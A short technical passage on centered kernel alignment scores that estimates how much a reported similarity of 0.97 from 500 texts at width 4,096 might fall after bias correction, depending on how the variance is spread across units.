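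When a paper uses ordinary CKA but gives the width and the number of texts, a reader can estimate how far the score might drop after bias correction. For a score of 0.97 from 500 independent texts at a width of 4,096, the bias formula gives a corrected value of about 0.72 if the variance is spread evenly over all the units, and close to 0.97 if a few directions account for nearly all of it. If the effective dimension is unknown, the corrected value could be anywhere in that range.
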